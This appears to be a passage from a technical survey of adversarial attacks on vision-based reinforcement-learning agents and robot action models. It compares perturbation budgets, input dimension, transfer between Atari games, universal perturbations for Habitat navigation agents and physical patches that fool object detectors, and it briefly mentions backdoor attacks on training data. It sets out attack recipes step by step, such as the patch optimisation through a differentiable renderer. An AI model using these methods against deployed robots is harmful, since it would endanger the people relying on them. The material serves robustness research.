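Newer test suites for VLAs measure several kinds of failure, only some of which involve an attacker. AttackVLA tests deliberate attacks, including adversarial inputs to a trained policy and backdoors. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that a chosen trigger later causes a particular behaviour. This requires access to training, so the results shouldn't be compared with those from FGSM or PGD.

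LIBERO-Plus tests natural variation by changing the object layout, camera position, robot's starting pose, lighting, background, instruction wording and sensor noise. It doesn't use the policy's gradients to choose these changes, so a policy that fails is brittle but hasn't necessarily failed against an adversary.

Eva-VLA combines natural variation with adversarial search. It varies object positions, lighting and patches, and uses an optimiser to search for the settings that cause the most failures. Awkward lighting can occur naturally, but deliberately searching for the worst lighting is adversarial. A score from such a search can't replace an average over all conditions, or vice versa, even when both are correct. For example, if a policy fails under 5 of 100 lighting conditions, it scores 95% on a test that averages over all 100, but 0% when a search finds one of the bad conditions.

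### Putting budgets on one scale

To convert a budget from the 0-to-1 scale to grey levels, multiply it by 255.

| Budget, 0 to 1 | Grey levels out of 255 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | Atari attacks by Huang and colleagues |
| 0.004 | 1 | Smallest Atari and Procgen budget in Oikarinen and colleagues |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | Universal perturbations by Tekgul and colleagues on Atari |
| 0.02 | 5 | Largest Atari and Procgen budget in Oikarinen and colleagues |
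| 0.059 | 15 | PGD comparison by Sun and colleagues |

The largest budget here is nearly 60 times the smallest, so "small perturbation" can mean very different things.

This works for ℓ∞ budgets, but other norms also depend on how many values the image has. Huang and colleagues made their budgets comparable with these limits:

‖η‖₂ ≤ ε√d and ‖η‖₁ ≤ εd

Here d is the number of input values, and each limit equals the size of a perturbation that changes every value by ε. For a stack of four Atari frames, d is 28,224 and √d is 168, so ε = 0.001 gives an ℓ2 limit of 0.168. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of the same ℓ2 length, spread evenly, changes each value by only 0.0004. An ℓ2 length is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the image size.

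Even when the limits match, an ℓ2 attacker has more freedom than an ℓ∞ attacker, because it could use the whole 0.168 to change a single pixel value by 43 grey levels.

*Consistent Attack* avoids the image-size problem by dividing the ℓ2 length by √d, which gives a typical change per value. Its budgets are 0.5 for colour images and 0.03 for depth maps, but it doesn't state the scale. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a typical change of 0.5 is half the distance from black to white and would ruin the image. If they run from 0 to 255, the same change is half a grey level and would be invisible. Depth changes should be measured in distance. If the depth map runs from 0 to 1 over ten metres, a change of 0.03 makes a wall appear 30 centimetres nearer or farther.

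A patch attack is limited by the area it covers, and no formula converts that area into an ε, which limits the change in grey levels across the whole image. Wu and colleagues used a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, and put it in the views from both of the robot's cameras.

### Rounding in a camera

Saving a frame in 8 bits rounds away very small perturbations. Huang and colleagues noted that, after this conversion, their frames attacked with a budget of 0.001 were indistinguishable from the originals.

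Rounding removes any change smaller than half a grey level, so an attack with a budget below about 0.002 has no effect. A budget of 0.01 allows a change of up to 2.55 levels, which is large enough to survive. Adding 2.55 to a pixel with the value 120 gives 122.55, which rounds to 123. That is a change of 3 levels, slightly over the budget, so a careful attacker would add exactly 2.

Rounding affects a physical attack differently, because the attack changes the light before the camera rounds the brightness values. A spot whose true brightness is 120.4 would normally be stored as 120. If the attacker brightens it by 0.255 of a level, the most that a budget of 0.001 allows, it becomes 120.655 and the camera stores 121. A spot at 120.1 would still be stored as 120 after the same change. If true brightness values are spread evenly between whole levels, about a quarter of the pixels move up by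 one level and the rest stay the same, so the perturbation becomes patchy but doesn't vanish. But the attacker would still have to control the brightness of a real scene to within a fraction of a grey level, which seems hopeless with a printed sticker and changing light.

Shrinking the image can also weaken an attack added to the full-size frame. Reducing a Doom frame from 320 × 240 to 84 × 84 replaces about every eleven pixels with one. If the resizing method averages them, the attack's fine pattern of brighter and darker dots can cancel out. Computing the attack on the small image avoids this, but requires access to the software between the camera and the network.

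### Comparing the damage

Atari studies report returns, Habitat studies report success and SPL, and driving studies may report collisions. Even within one experiment, different measures can rank attacks differently. Wang and colleagues designed one type of patch on LIBERO images and again on real BridgeData images. The BridgeData version caused a larger action discrepancy (32.6% against 21.0%) but a slightly lower failure rate in LIBERO (96.8% against 99.8%). They measured each discrepancy on the images used to design the patch, so a larger discrepancy on real images didn't imply more failures in the simulator.

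Plain percentages don't work for returns that can be negative. A Pong agent that goes from 21 to −21 has lost "200%" of its score. The Doom agent in Sun and colleagues went from 75.4 to −354 under one attack, a loss of 570%, which doesn't mean that Doom agents are nearly three times as fragile. A better measure is the normalised drop:

normalised drop = (clean score − attacked score) / (clean score − floor)

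The floor is the score of a policy with no skill, such as random play. For difficult tasks measured by success rate, it is usually close to zero. In Pong, random play scores about −20.4, so the 42-point drop is 101% of the 41.4 points between the unattacked agent's score and the floor. A value above 100% means the attacked agent does worse than random. The Doom figures can't be converted without a random-play score for the same scenario.

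An agent's baseline skill matters just as much for success rates. Wang and colleagues tested a patch designed on BridgeData images against OpenVLA agents on two LIBERO suites. LIBERO-Object involves handling different objects, while LIBERO-Long has longer, multi-step tasks. Each suite has ten tasks, with 50 attempts at each.

| | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|
| Success without attack | 88.4% | 53.7% |
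| Success with patch | 43.0% | 27.2% |
| Drop in percentage points | 45.4 | 26.5 |
| Normalised drop, floor of zero | 51% | 49% |

The agent on LIBERO-Long looks more vulnerable when measured by failure rate under attack (72.8%, against 57.0% on LIBERO-Object), but the agent on LIBERO-Object looks more vulnerable when measured by the drop in percentage points. The normalised drop is about half for both, and the two-point difference between them is negligible because failure rates varied widely from task to task within each suite.

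The normalised drop is unreliable when the clean score is near the minimum. If an agent succeeds in 4 of 100 episodes and an attack reduces this to 2, the drop is 50%, but two unlucky episodes could account for it. The number of episodes also varies widely between studies. Oikarinen and colleagues averaged 20 runs for each Atari result and 1,000 for each Procgen result, while Sun and colleagues averaged 10.

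Benchmarks can differ in other ways even when the budget and the measure match. Oikarinen and colleagues ran ten-step PGD with the same three budgets on Atari and Procgen, but their Procgen agents used a much larger network and a different learning algorithm. A difference in the normalised drop could therefore come from the images, the network or the training. Simulators can also introduce differences. Wu and colleagues found that reloading a standard LIBERO save file could change some pixels by as much as 198 grey levels, even though the saved physics was identical. They had to save extra information about the scene and the robot's controller before they could compare attacks from the same starting point.

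## How do Atari frames differ from realistic images, and should that change vulnerability?

Atari frames are smaller than most camera images, with flatter backgrounds and fewer colours, and the object that matters most may cover only a pixel or two. Episodes of the same game also look very similar. These differences don't all affect vulnerability in the same direction, and none gives a good reason to expect realistic images alone to protect an agent. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, because it's fairly easy to alter one property of a photo collection and retrain a classifier on it.

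### More inputs

Suppose a policy computes a score w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d from d inputs. As in the three-pixel example, a coordinated change of ε to every input can shift the score by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

If the average weight stayed the same size, this shift would grow in proportion to d, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued. But Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) that networks with more inputs start training with smaller weights, because otherwise a neuron with thousands of inputs would produce very large outputs. The typical size of a starting weight is proportional to 1/√d, so the total size of d such weights grows as √d.

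A stack of four Atari frames has 28,224 inputs, and the square root of that is 168. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, with a square root of about 388, so the same ε shifts the score about 2.3 times as far. The extra inputs don't increase the effect of random noise, which mostly cancels out.

The same calculation for other agents gives:

| Input | Number of values | Predicted shift, relative to Atari |
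|---|---|---|
| One 84 × 84 grey frame (Doom and AirSim agents in Sun and colleagues) | 7,056 | 0.5 |
| Procgen, 64 × 64 colour | 12,288 | 0.7 |
| Four 84 × 84 grey Atari frames | 28,224 | 1 |
| 224 × 224 colour (OpenVLA) | 150,528 | 2.3 |
| Habitat, 256 × 256 colour | 196,608 | 2.6 |

The predicted vulnerability depends on the size of the input, not on how realistic it looks. An agent driving through rendered streets would be half as vulnerable as a standard Pong agent because its input is smaller.

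Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √d growth for a wide range of networks, but only at the start of training. A trained network doesn't have to follow it. For example, if an image is enlarged by copying each pixel into a 2 by 2 block, a network could average each block and then process the result exactly as a network for the small image would. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no average does either, so the two networks would be equally robust.

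Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a general version of this. They enlarged MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, by copying pixels in this way. Doubling the width doubles the ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed to defeat the best possible classifier, but there are four times as many pixels, so the change per pixel stays the same. But their ordinarily trained classifiers became much easier to fool as the images grew. When they used adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked images, the required ℓ2 length doubled with the width, as the theorem predicts.

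Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much the same with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They enlarged the photographs from 32 pixels across to 64, 128 and 256, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, vulnerability grew roughly as √d. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about the point where the growth disappeared.

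Since most of the agents in attack experiments had ordinary training, a factor of 2.3 is a reasonable first guess for them. This factor is modest. If a budget of 0.001 halves an Atari agent's score, then by this estimate about 0.0004 would halve the score of a similar agent with a 224 by 224 colour input. Both budgets are far below one grey level.

Copied pixels also lack the extra detail that is the main benefit of a better camera. In a further experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues shrank photographs that were originally 256 pixels across. Vulnerability depended on size in much the same way, but adversarial training balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones. More pixels can therefore help a network resist attacks if it learns to use the extra detail.

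### Pixels that never change

To play Pong, an agent needs to know where the ball is, where it's heading, and where the two paddles are. That is about half a dozen numbers, spread over 28,224 inputs. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) argues that this kind of gap is itself a cause of vulnerability.

Suppose a background pixel has the value 0.3 in every training frame. Its weight w always adds the same 0.3w to the score, so training does little to shrink w. An attacker who brightens the pixel by ε then shifts the score by εw, even though the pixel carried no information about the game during training. Haldar and colleagues proved that, for two-layer networks, the more the number of inputs exceeds the number of ways the data vary, the smaller a successful perturbation can be.

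MNIST digits have 784 pixels but vary in only an estimated 13 to 38 independent ways. CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072 values and vary in about 9 to 32 ways. These estimates don't cover games, but the gap for Pong is clearly very large. If a larger gap makes a model more vulnerable, as this argument holds, an Atari agent should be more vulnerable than an agent whose view has as many pixels but varies more.

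In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) set the pixels of a frame to zero one at a time and recorded how much worse the agent's new choice of action was, according to its own Q-values. In RoadRunner, an ordinarily trained agent was most sensitive to several rows in a part of the screen that the player can't enter. But a region outside the playing area can be informative. In BankHeist, one of the sensitive areas was the fuel gauge, and the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. The test also can't detect sensitivity to a black background, since setting a black pixel to zero changes nothing.

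### Flat colours and dense texture

By a different argument, simple images should be easier to protect. If every pixel is either black (0) or white (1), an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can only raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7. A network that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 will undo the attack completely. Rounding a photograph this way would discard information, because 0.4 and 0.6 may both be meaningful shades.

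*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea by pushing the pixel values of CIFAR-10 photographs towards 0 and 1. At the paper's level 16 setting, 0.6 becomes about 0.91 and 0.4 becomes about 0.09. The objects remain recognisable, and an ordinarily trained network classifies them almost as well as before.

They then adversarially trained a separate network on each version and attacked it with PGD at a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under attack rose from 43.2% on the original photographs to 79.7% at level 16, while accuracy without an attack fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. At level 16, the attack therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

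Pictures that were harder to classify weren't necessarily harder to protect from attacks, either. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, a network trained with adversarial training classified 81.2% of pictures correctly without an attack and 65.3% with one. When Ding and colleagues reduced the clothes to black-and-white outlines, accuracy was 87.2% without an attack and 86.6% with one.

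The cause is less clear than the rounding example suggests. Letting the attacker go beyond the normal range of brightness made no real difference, so the reason is probably not that pixels at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction and leave the attacker less room. Greater distance between classes, which could result from pushing pixels to the extremes, doesn't seem to be the full explanation either. Ding and colleagues made versions of MNIST with equal distances between classes, and robustness still differed between versions.

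Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels. The two have almost the same number of inputs (3,072 and 3,136) and ten classes each, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater complexity of photographs. They also proved that, for any class a classifier assigns to no more than half of all possible images, the share of that class's images that are either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a successful attack is at least

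1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here U measures how tightly the class is packed into one part of the space of possible images. For pure television static, U is 1, and ε = 1 guarantees a share of at least 99.97%. Spread evenly over 28,224 inputs, that ε changes each one by about one and a half grey levels. The guarantee weakens as U grows, and with ε = 1 there is no guarantee once U passes about 3,400. Atari frames occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so the theorem doesn't show that Atari agents are vulnerable. It doesn't clearly show that agents with cameras are vulnerable either, since street scenes are nothing like static. It does give a reason to think that more varied and complicated images are harder to defend.

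All of this concerns how robust a network could become, but ordinary Atari agents fall short of that. Although the screens are mostly flat colour, Huang and colleagues could halve the agents' scores by changing each input by a quarter of a grey level. Training had never required the agents to ignore such changes, so they didn't learn to.

Agents trained to resist attacks do better, but only when the changes to their input are small enough. Tekgul and colleagues tested a DQN agent trained with SA-MDP, a method that penalises the agent for changing its preferred action when its input changes slightly. In Pong, it kept its perfect score of 21 against five attacks at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 0.02 the same attacks reduced its average score to between −14.6 and −21. By contrast, adversarially trained MNIST classifiers can keep 89.3% accuracy at ε = 0.3. The comparison is a little unfair, because SA-MDP's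 guarantee for these agents covers changes of only 1/255, but it shows that flat images are far from ensuring robustness.

The cleanest test would be to change only the background of an Atari game. *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018) replaced the black pixels in Atari frames with video of cars driving, using consecutive frames so that the background moved naturally. The rules, rewards and actions stayed the same. The paper studied how well agents learn these games and included no adversarial attacks. Attacking two agents with the same network and budget, one trained on the plain game and one on the video version, would separate the effect of texture from almost everything else that differs between Pong and a driving simulator.

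Texture also affects how easily a person would notice an attack. Shafahi and colleagues show a photograph of an ox in which an ℓ∞ perturbation visibly distorts the smooth sky, while an attack limited to a small number of pixels is hard to see in the grass. Attacks with the same budget can therefore differ in visibility, so an attacker who only needs to avoid notice could often use a larger budget in a cluttered room than on a plain Atari screen.

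### A ball two pixels wide

The ball in Breakout is a pixel or two across after preprocessing, while a nearby pedestrian in a full-size camera image may cover hundreds of pixels. Whether this difference affects vulnerability depends on the kind of attack.

A simple detector might add up how far an object's pixels differ from the background. A ball covering two pixels, each 0.5 brighter than its surroundings, gives a signal of 1. A pedestrian covering 800 pixels, each differing by 0.2, gives a signal of 160. An attacker who can set any four pixels to any value can erase the ball's signal, but can remove at most 4 of the pedestrian's 160.

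With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every pixel, but only slightly. If the detector looked only at the object, a budget of 0.01 would remove 0.02 from the ball's signal (2%) and 8 from the pedestrian's (5%). The pedestrian's larger size would give it no advantage, and it would do slightly worse than the ball because its contrast is lower.

Real networks also respond to the background. Suppose the detector gives every background pixel a stray weight of 0.02, positive or negative. In an 84 by 84 frame, the attacker can then use the background to shift the score by another 1.41, more than the ball's whole signal. In a 224 by 224 grey image, the background adds about 10, which brings the total shift to 18, compared with the pedestrian's signal of 160. So a large object can protect an agent against both kinds of attack if the network combines evidence from the whole object. A network that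 recognises pedestrians mainly by their shoes loses most of this protection.

The one-pixel attacks by Qu and colleagues fit the first half of the argument. Some ordinary image processing also badly damages small objects. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, replaced each pixel of a Pong frame with the median of the 3 by 3 square around it, and the agent lost every game 21–0. This filter removes anything that fills fewer than five of the nine pixels, which may include the ball. If so, the agent lost because the picture no longer showed what it needed, not because it misread a slightly blurred picture.

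There is less evidence about large objects. None of these experiments varied the size of the important object while keeping the task and network the same. Realistic scenes also contain small objects that affect the agent's decision, such as a distant traffic light or a pedestrian far enough away to look as small as the ball.

### Coarse and fine patterns

Any image is a combination of patterns with different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes across large areas, such as a wall getting darker towards one end. High frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next, such as a fine checkerboard. Whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency depends on the images, though people often think of them as high-frequency noise.

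Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, ran PGD against classifiers and measured which perturbation frequencies affected the output most. These were mainly high frequencies for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, and low to middle frequencies for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of more detailed photographs. The same pattern also appeared with other network designs and image sizes. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also found that CIFAR models were sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while models trained on a smaller version of ImageNet were sensitive mainly to low ones.

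Maiya and colleagues also trained networks on images missing 90% of the lowest frequency band. Accuracy on normal images fell by about 2% for CIFAR-10 and about 35% for ImageNet. The ImageNet classifiers evidently relied much more on coarse patterns, which may explain why coarse perturbations hurt them.

In 2021, Korkmaz studied policy vulnerabilities in agents playing the Atari games RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. She used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the agent choose a different action, and kept only perturbations below 1/255. She then used a Fourier transform to split each perturbation into its spatial frequencies and added up the energy at each one.

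The perturbations for ordinary agents had more of their energy at high frequencies than those for agents trained with SA-DDQN, a version of the SA-MDP method. SA-DDQN has a guarantee for changes of up to 1/255, but Korkmaz found perturbations within that limit that changed the agents' actions. She later found that Carlini–Wagner perturbations also increased the high-frequency content of Riverraid frames. In both respects, ordinary Atari agents look more like CIFAR-10 classifiers than ImageNet ones.

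If agents trained on detailed images behave like ImageNet classifiers, the most effective perturbations against them should be coarser than those against Atari agents, though they could need to be either larger or smaller in magnitude. Coarse patterns are more likely to survive in practical attacks, where images may be captured by a camera, because shrinking or blurring an image removes fine patterns first. Direct transfer from Atari is also less likely, because a fine pattern computed for Pong would put much of its energy into spatial frequencies to which the new agent is less sensitive.

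A rule based on frequency alone would be too simple, though. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes work in which high frequencies dominated successful universal perturbations. The attack method and the network's training also affect which frequencies dominate, and an agent that steers a car may use different parts of an image than a classifier that identifies cars.

### Do different games share weaknesses?

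Most transfer experiments use a substitute agent trained on the victim's game. Korkmaz (2021) tested the harder case of transfer between games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of a task, here a game. Korkmaz computed a perturbation for one random frame of one game and added it to every frame of a different game.

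She limited the perturbation's ℓ2 length to a level where random noise of that size did little harm. The table shows the drop in score, averaged over ten episodes and normalised so that 1 means the agent did as badly as if it had always chosen the worst action. The elastic-net attack is a variant of Carlini–Wagner that concentrates the change in fewer pixels.

| Game attacked | Random noise | Carlini–Wagner, from another game | Elastic-net, from another game |
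|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The elastic-net perturbations did considerable damage in all six games. In three of them, a perturbation from another game did at least as much damage as one from the game itself. Some perturbations also worked on agents trained to resist attacks. For example, one computed on an ordinary CrazyClimber agent caused a drop of 0.66 for a resistant agent in Pong.

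Korkmaz concludes that agents in different games learn some of the same fragile features, and that these features belong to the game environments rather than to a particular agent or training method. The perturbations do transfer between games, which is surprising because the games look different and have different goals. But Korkmaz's explanation goes further than the evidence. With Carlini–Wagner, the transferred perturbation did no more harm than random noise in three of the six games. If the weakness were simply a property of the environments, it shouldn't depend so much on the attack method.

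The random-noise control is also incomplete, because it spreads Gaussian noise of the same norm over the whole frame, while elastic-net perturbations may act more like the bright dots in Huang and colleagues' ℓ1 attacks. Such dots could disturb any agent that looks for small objects. A better control would shuffle the perturbation's own values into random positions. If the shuffled version did as much damage, the exact pattern wouldn't matter.

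Another possible reason is that constantly pushing an agent towards one action can be disastrous. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed decisions switched to the same action, and the agent got stuck in a position where almost any other action would have freed it. A perturbation can cause this without containing anything that both games share.

These experiments show that a perturbation can transfer between tasks, which is the strongest sense of "carry over". But all the games went through the same kind of preprocessing, and the main experiments used the same learning algorithm. Moving between Atari games is a much smaller change than moving from Atari frames to camera images.

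### Predictable episodes and varied scenes

An Atari agent sees its world from a fixed position, so the walls, score and background are always in the same place. Korkmaz's 2023 study shows how much agents can depend on this. Moving each BankHeist frame by one pixel horizontally and one vertically produced a normalised performance drop of 0.985, and rotating each frame by 1.4 degrees produced a drop of 0.997. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which needs access to the network, produced a drop of 0.982.

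A robot or a simulated walker sees its surroundings from many angles during training, so it should cope better with a one-pixel shift. This training wouldn't necessarily protect it against FGSM or PGD, which search for changes the agent hasn't learned to ignore. Oikarinen and colleagues trained their Procgen agents on 200 levels, and PGD still halved the score of the one playing Jumper.

Variety among frames should matter more for universal perturbations, where one pattern has to work on every frame. A simple way to make such a pattern is to average the gradients from many frames and take the sign of the result. This works almost as well as computing a gradient for each frame if the frames are nearly identical, because their gradients are similar, but unrelated gradients mostly cancel. With 100 unrelated gradients, the pattern has only about a tenth of FGSM's first-order effect on each frame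 used to make it and, on average, no first-order effect on new frames.

Tekgul and colleagues suspected that this was why an averaging attack worked so well on Atari. To check, they applied it to VGG-16, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet, whose photographs have little in common with one another. With a budget of 10 grey levels (0.039), the attack changed the classifier's answer on at most 30% of images. With a quarter of that budget, it had made the DQN agent lose every game of Pong. For comparison, they cite a published figure of 78% for the original universal-perturbation method, which searches for a pattern image by image instead of averaging gradients.

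This supports the idea that averaging works better when frames are similar, but the test was small. The victim was a classifier, not an agent, and Tekgul and colleagues measured only the 30% figure themselves, so differences in set-up could explain part of the gap.

ImageNet also differs from Pong more than most agents' inputs would. Its photographs show unrelated subjects, such as dogs and teapots, whereas a robot crossing a room sees nearly the same view from one moment to the next and may work in the same room every day. An averaging attack on such a robot could do better than 30%. The published 78% shows that a fixed pattern can fool a network on most of a highly varied set of photographs, so varied scenes may stop a crude universal attack but not a better one.

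## Can agents that navigate photorealistic buildings be attacked in the same way?

*Consistent Attack* comes closest to repeating the Atari experiments with realistic images. The researchers took PPO agents that Habitat's developers had trained to walk to a given point in a scanned building, and added one fixed pattern to every frame. On the Gibson dataset, the success rate of the agent that received colour images fell from 83% to between 1% and 5%, depending on how the researchers computed the pattern. On the Matterport3D dataset, it fell from 51% to 2% or less. The agent that received depth images fell from 92% to between 5% and 44% on Gibson.

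An attack method that works on Atari agents therefore also works on these agents, with a new pattern computed for each. Which kind of agent is more fragile depends on the size of the pattern, which takes some work to determine.

### One pattern for a whole walk

The simplest way to compute a universal perturbation for an agent is to treat its frames as a pile of unrelated photographs. The attacker records some ordinary episodes and notes the agent's most probable action a in each frame s. They then look for the pattern δ that makes those actions least probable on average, by minimising

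E[ π(a | s + δ) ]

where π(a | s + δ) is the probability that the policy chooses a after the attacker adds the pattern. The loss is essentially the one Huang and colleagues used on Atari.

This approach ignores that some frames matter more than others and that the attack itself changes which frames the agent sees. For example, if the pattern steers the agent into a wardrobe, the agent will spend a while looking at wardrobe doors, which may not appear in the recorded episodes.

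To see why the first point matters, suppose an agent passes through an open room and then a doorway. In the open room, walking forward leads to a future reward of 8, and turning leads to 7.9. At the doorway, walking forward leads to 10 and turning leads to 2. Pattern A makes the agent 30 percentage points less likely to walk forward in the open room and 10 points less likely at the doorway. Pattern B makes it 10 points less likely in the open room and 30 points less likely at the doorway. The simple method gives both patterns the same score, since each removes 40 points. But A reduces the agent's expected reward by 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.83, while B reduces it by 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 8 = 2.41, nearly three times as much.

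*Consistent Attack* therefore optimises the return over the whole episode. If J is the expected return when δ is on every frame, its gradient is

∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ + δ) ]

where both gradients are with respect to δ. Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward still to come if the agent takes action aₜ at time t and the pattern stays in place afterwards. The factor γᵗ, with γ a little below 1, gives later rewards slightly less weight. The last term shows how to change each pixel to make the action more probable. The attacker moves δ in the opposite direction, which makes rewarding actions less probable, most of all where a lot of reward depends on them. The average runs over episodes in which the agent was already seeing the pattern, which deals with the wardrobe problem.

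The attacker can use the formula without calculating how the view of the building changes as the agent moves. A policy that sees s + δ behaves exactly like some other policy that sees s. The pattern δ can therefore be treated like a network's parameters in training, and the formula follows from the policy gradient theorem, a standard theorem about training policies.

Q is hard to estimate while δ keeps changing, so the researchers tried two approximations. Reward UAP runs whole episodes with the current pattern and replaces Q with the reward the agent collected after each step. Trajectory UAP updates the pattern after every step, before the outcome of the episode is known, so it gives every step the same weight and makes the action the agent has just taken less probable.

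An earlier draft of the paper tested weaker agents and reported these results for the depth agent on Gibson. Each attack learned its pattern from a single episode.

| Attack | Success rate | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | Not given |
| Frames treated as unrelated | 8% | 84 |
| Reward UAP | 13% | 173 |
| Trajectory UAP | 3% | 259 |

The simple method caused most of the drop in performance, so the agent is vulnerable even to an unsophisticated attack. Trajectory UAP was the most effective, although it doesn't account for how much each frame matters. Its advantage over the simple method probably comes from learning on frames that the agent sees while under attack. It also made the agent bump into things three times as often, in episodes of at most 500 actions, which would matter more to the owner of a real robot than the difference of a few points in success rate.

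With five episodes to learn from, Reward UAP became the strongest attack in a smaller test of 100 episodes and cut the agent's success rate to 1%. Small differences in that test are not very reliable, though, because several rows list an SPL higher than the success rate. That is impossible, since SPL gives each successful episode a score of at most 1.

The experiments also lack a control with random noise of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the navigation agents' drop in performance comes from the particular pattern and how much from any disturbance at all. Tekgul and colleagues ran that control on Atari, and the noise caused no significant drop. The draft also doesn't make clear whether the same pattern was used in all 994 Gibson episodes or each episode got its own. Only a shared pattern would show that what an attacker learns in one building works in another.

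### Half a grey level, or half the range?

The published budget is 0.5, but the colour scale is not stated. The budget is half a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 255 (about 0.002 on a 0-to-1 scale), or half the distance from black to white if they run from 0 to 1.

Habitat's sample code suggests that the size of the attacker's pattern is half a grey level. AI Habitat's *Habitat API Demo* displays colour observations as 8-bit images without rescaling them, but multiplies depth observations by 255 first. So colour leaves the simulator on a scale of 0 to 255 and depth on a scale of 0 to 1. This isn't proof, because a policy may rescale its input, and an attacker could add the pattern after that step.

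The paper's draft also suggests that the published colour budget was larger because the colour values were on a larger scale. The draft used a budget of 0.03 for both sensors and described it as close to 10/255, so it seems to have been set on a 0-to-1 scale. With that budget, the simple attack had already cut the colour agent's success on Gibson from 64% to 19%. The published version kept 0.03 for depth but used 0.5 for colour. On a 0-to-1 scale, that would be a seventeenfold increase, enough to wreck the image, which would be a strange choice when 0.03 already worked.

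I think the budget is very probably half a grey level, but only the attack's code could confirm that. If so, the colour agents are about as fragile as Atari agents. Huang and colleagues often halved Atari scores with a budget of 0.001, and Tekgul and colleagues needed 0.004 to cut every agent's return by more than half with a fixed pattern. However, the budget here limits the ℓ2 norm, which gives the attacker more freedom than their budgets did.

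As a share of each sensor's range, the depth budget of 0.03 is about 15 times the colour budget. Yet the depth agent succeeded in 44% of Gibson episodes under one of the attacks, while the colour agent never exceeded 5%. Depth maps may be harder to attack, although a change in distance and a change in colour aren't really comparable.

*Consistent Attack* suggests applying the pattern by sticking a patch on the sensor, but a patch couldn't reproduce such a faint colour pattern. The attacker would also need physical access to the robot.

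### Patches on the furniture

An attacker without access to the robot may still be able to alter the furniture around it. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) put patches on objects in HM3D buildings. Their agent had to find an object of a given kind, such as a chair, without being told where it was. The attack targeted only the agent's separate object detector, Mask R-CNN, which outlines the objects in each frame.

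A patch on a television has to work from the left, from the right, from across the room and from up close. To achieve this, Chen and colleagues used a differentiable renderer, a program that draws a 3D scene and also calculates how each pixel in the picture would change if the scene changed slightly. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker places virtual cameras in circles of different sizes around the object, and keeps the views in which the detector recognises it.
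2. The renderer draws the object with the patch from those views.
3. The attacker measures how badly the detector does, and traces the gradient back through the detector and the renderer to the colours of the patch.
4. PGD changes the colours to increase the detector's errors, over 100 rounds.
5. The attacker then adjusts the patch's transparency in the same way, which makes it less conspicuous.

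In a test on one television, the detector missed it in 19% of views without a patch and in 30% with a patch of random colours. A patch designed from a single view raised the miss rate to 74%, one designed from 20 views raised it to 89%, and adjusting the transparency raised it to 98%.

According to the paper, these figures come from 100 views that weren't used to design the patch. But 98.35% of 100 isn't a whole number. All the percentages in the test fit a total of 121 views, so the count may include the 20 design views. That could make the patches look slightly more effective than they are, but it can't explain a jump from 30% to 98%.

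The effect on navigation was much smaller. The table also includes a 2020 attack by Liu, Huang and colleagues that repaints the object's whole surface instead of adding a patch.

| Target | Success, no attack | Success, patch | Success, repainted | SPL, no attack | SPL, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 100% | 60% | 100% | 63% | 15% |
| Plant | 94% | 63% | 38% | 27% | 8% |
| Bed | 94% | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
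| Chair | 100% | 83% | 100% | 65% | 47% |
| Sofa | 100% | 79% | 100% | 57% | 42% |
| Toilet | 81% | 56% | 75% | 43% | 27% |
| Average | 95% | 72% | 84% | 52% | 31% |

The repainted television is the oddest case. The detector missed it in 85% of views, but the agent found it every time.

### Why the agent still finds the television

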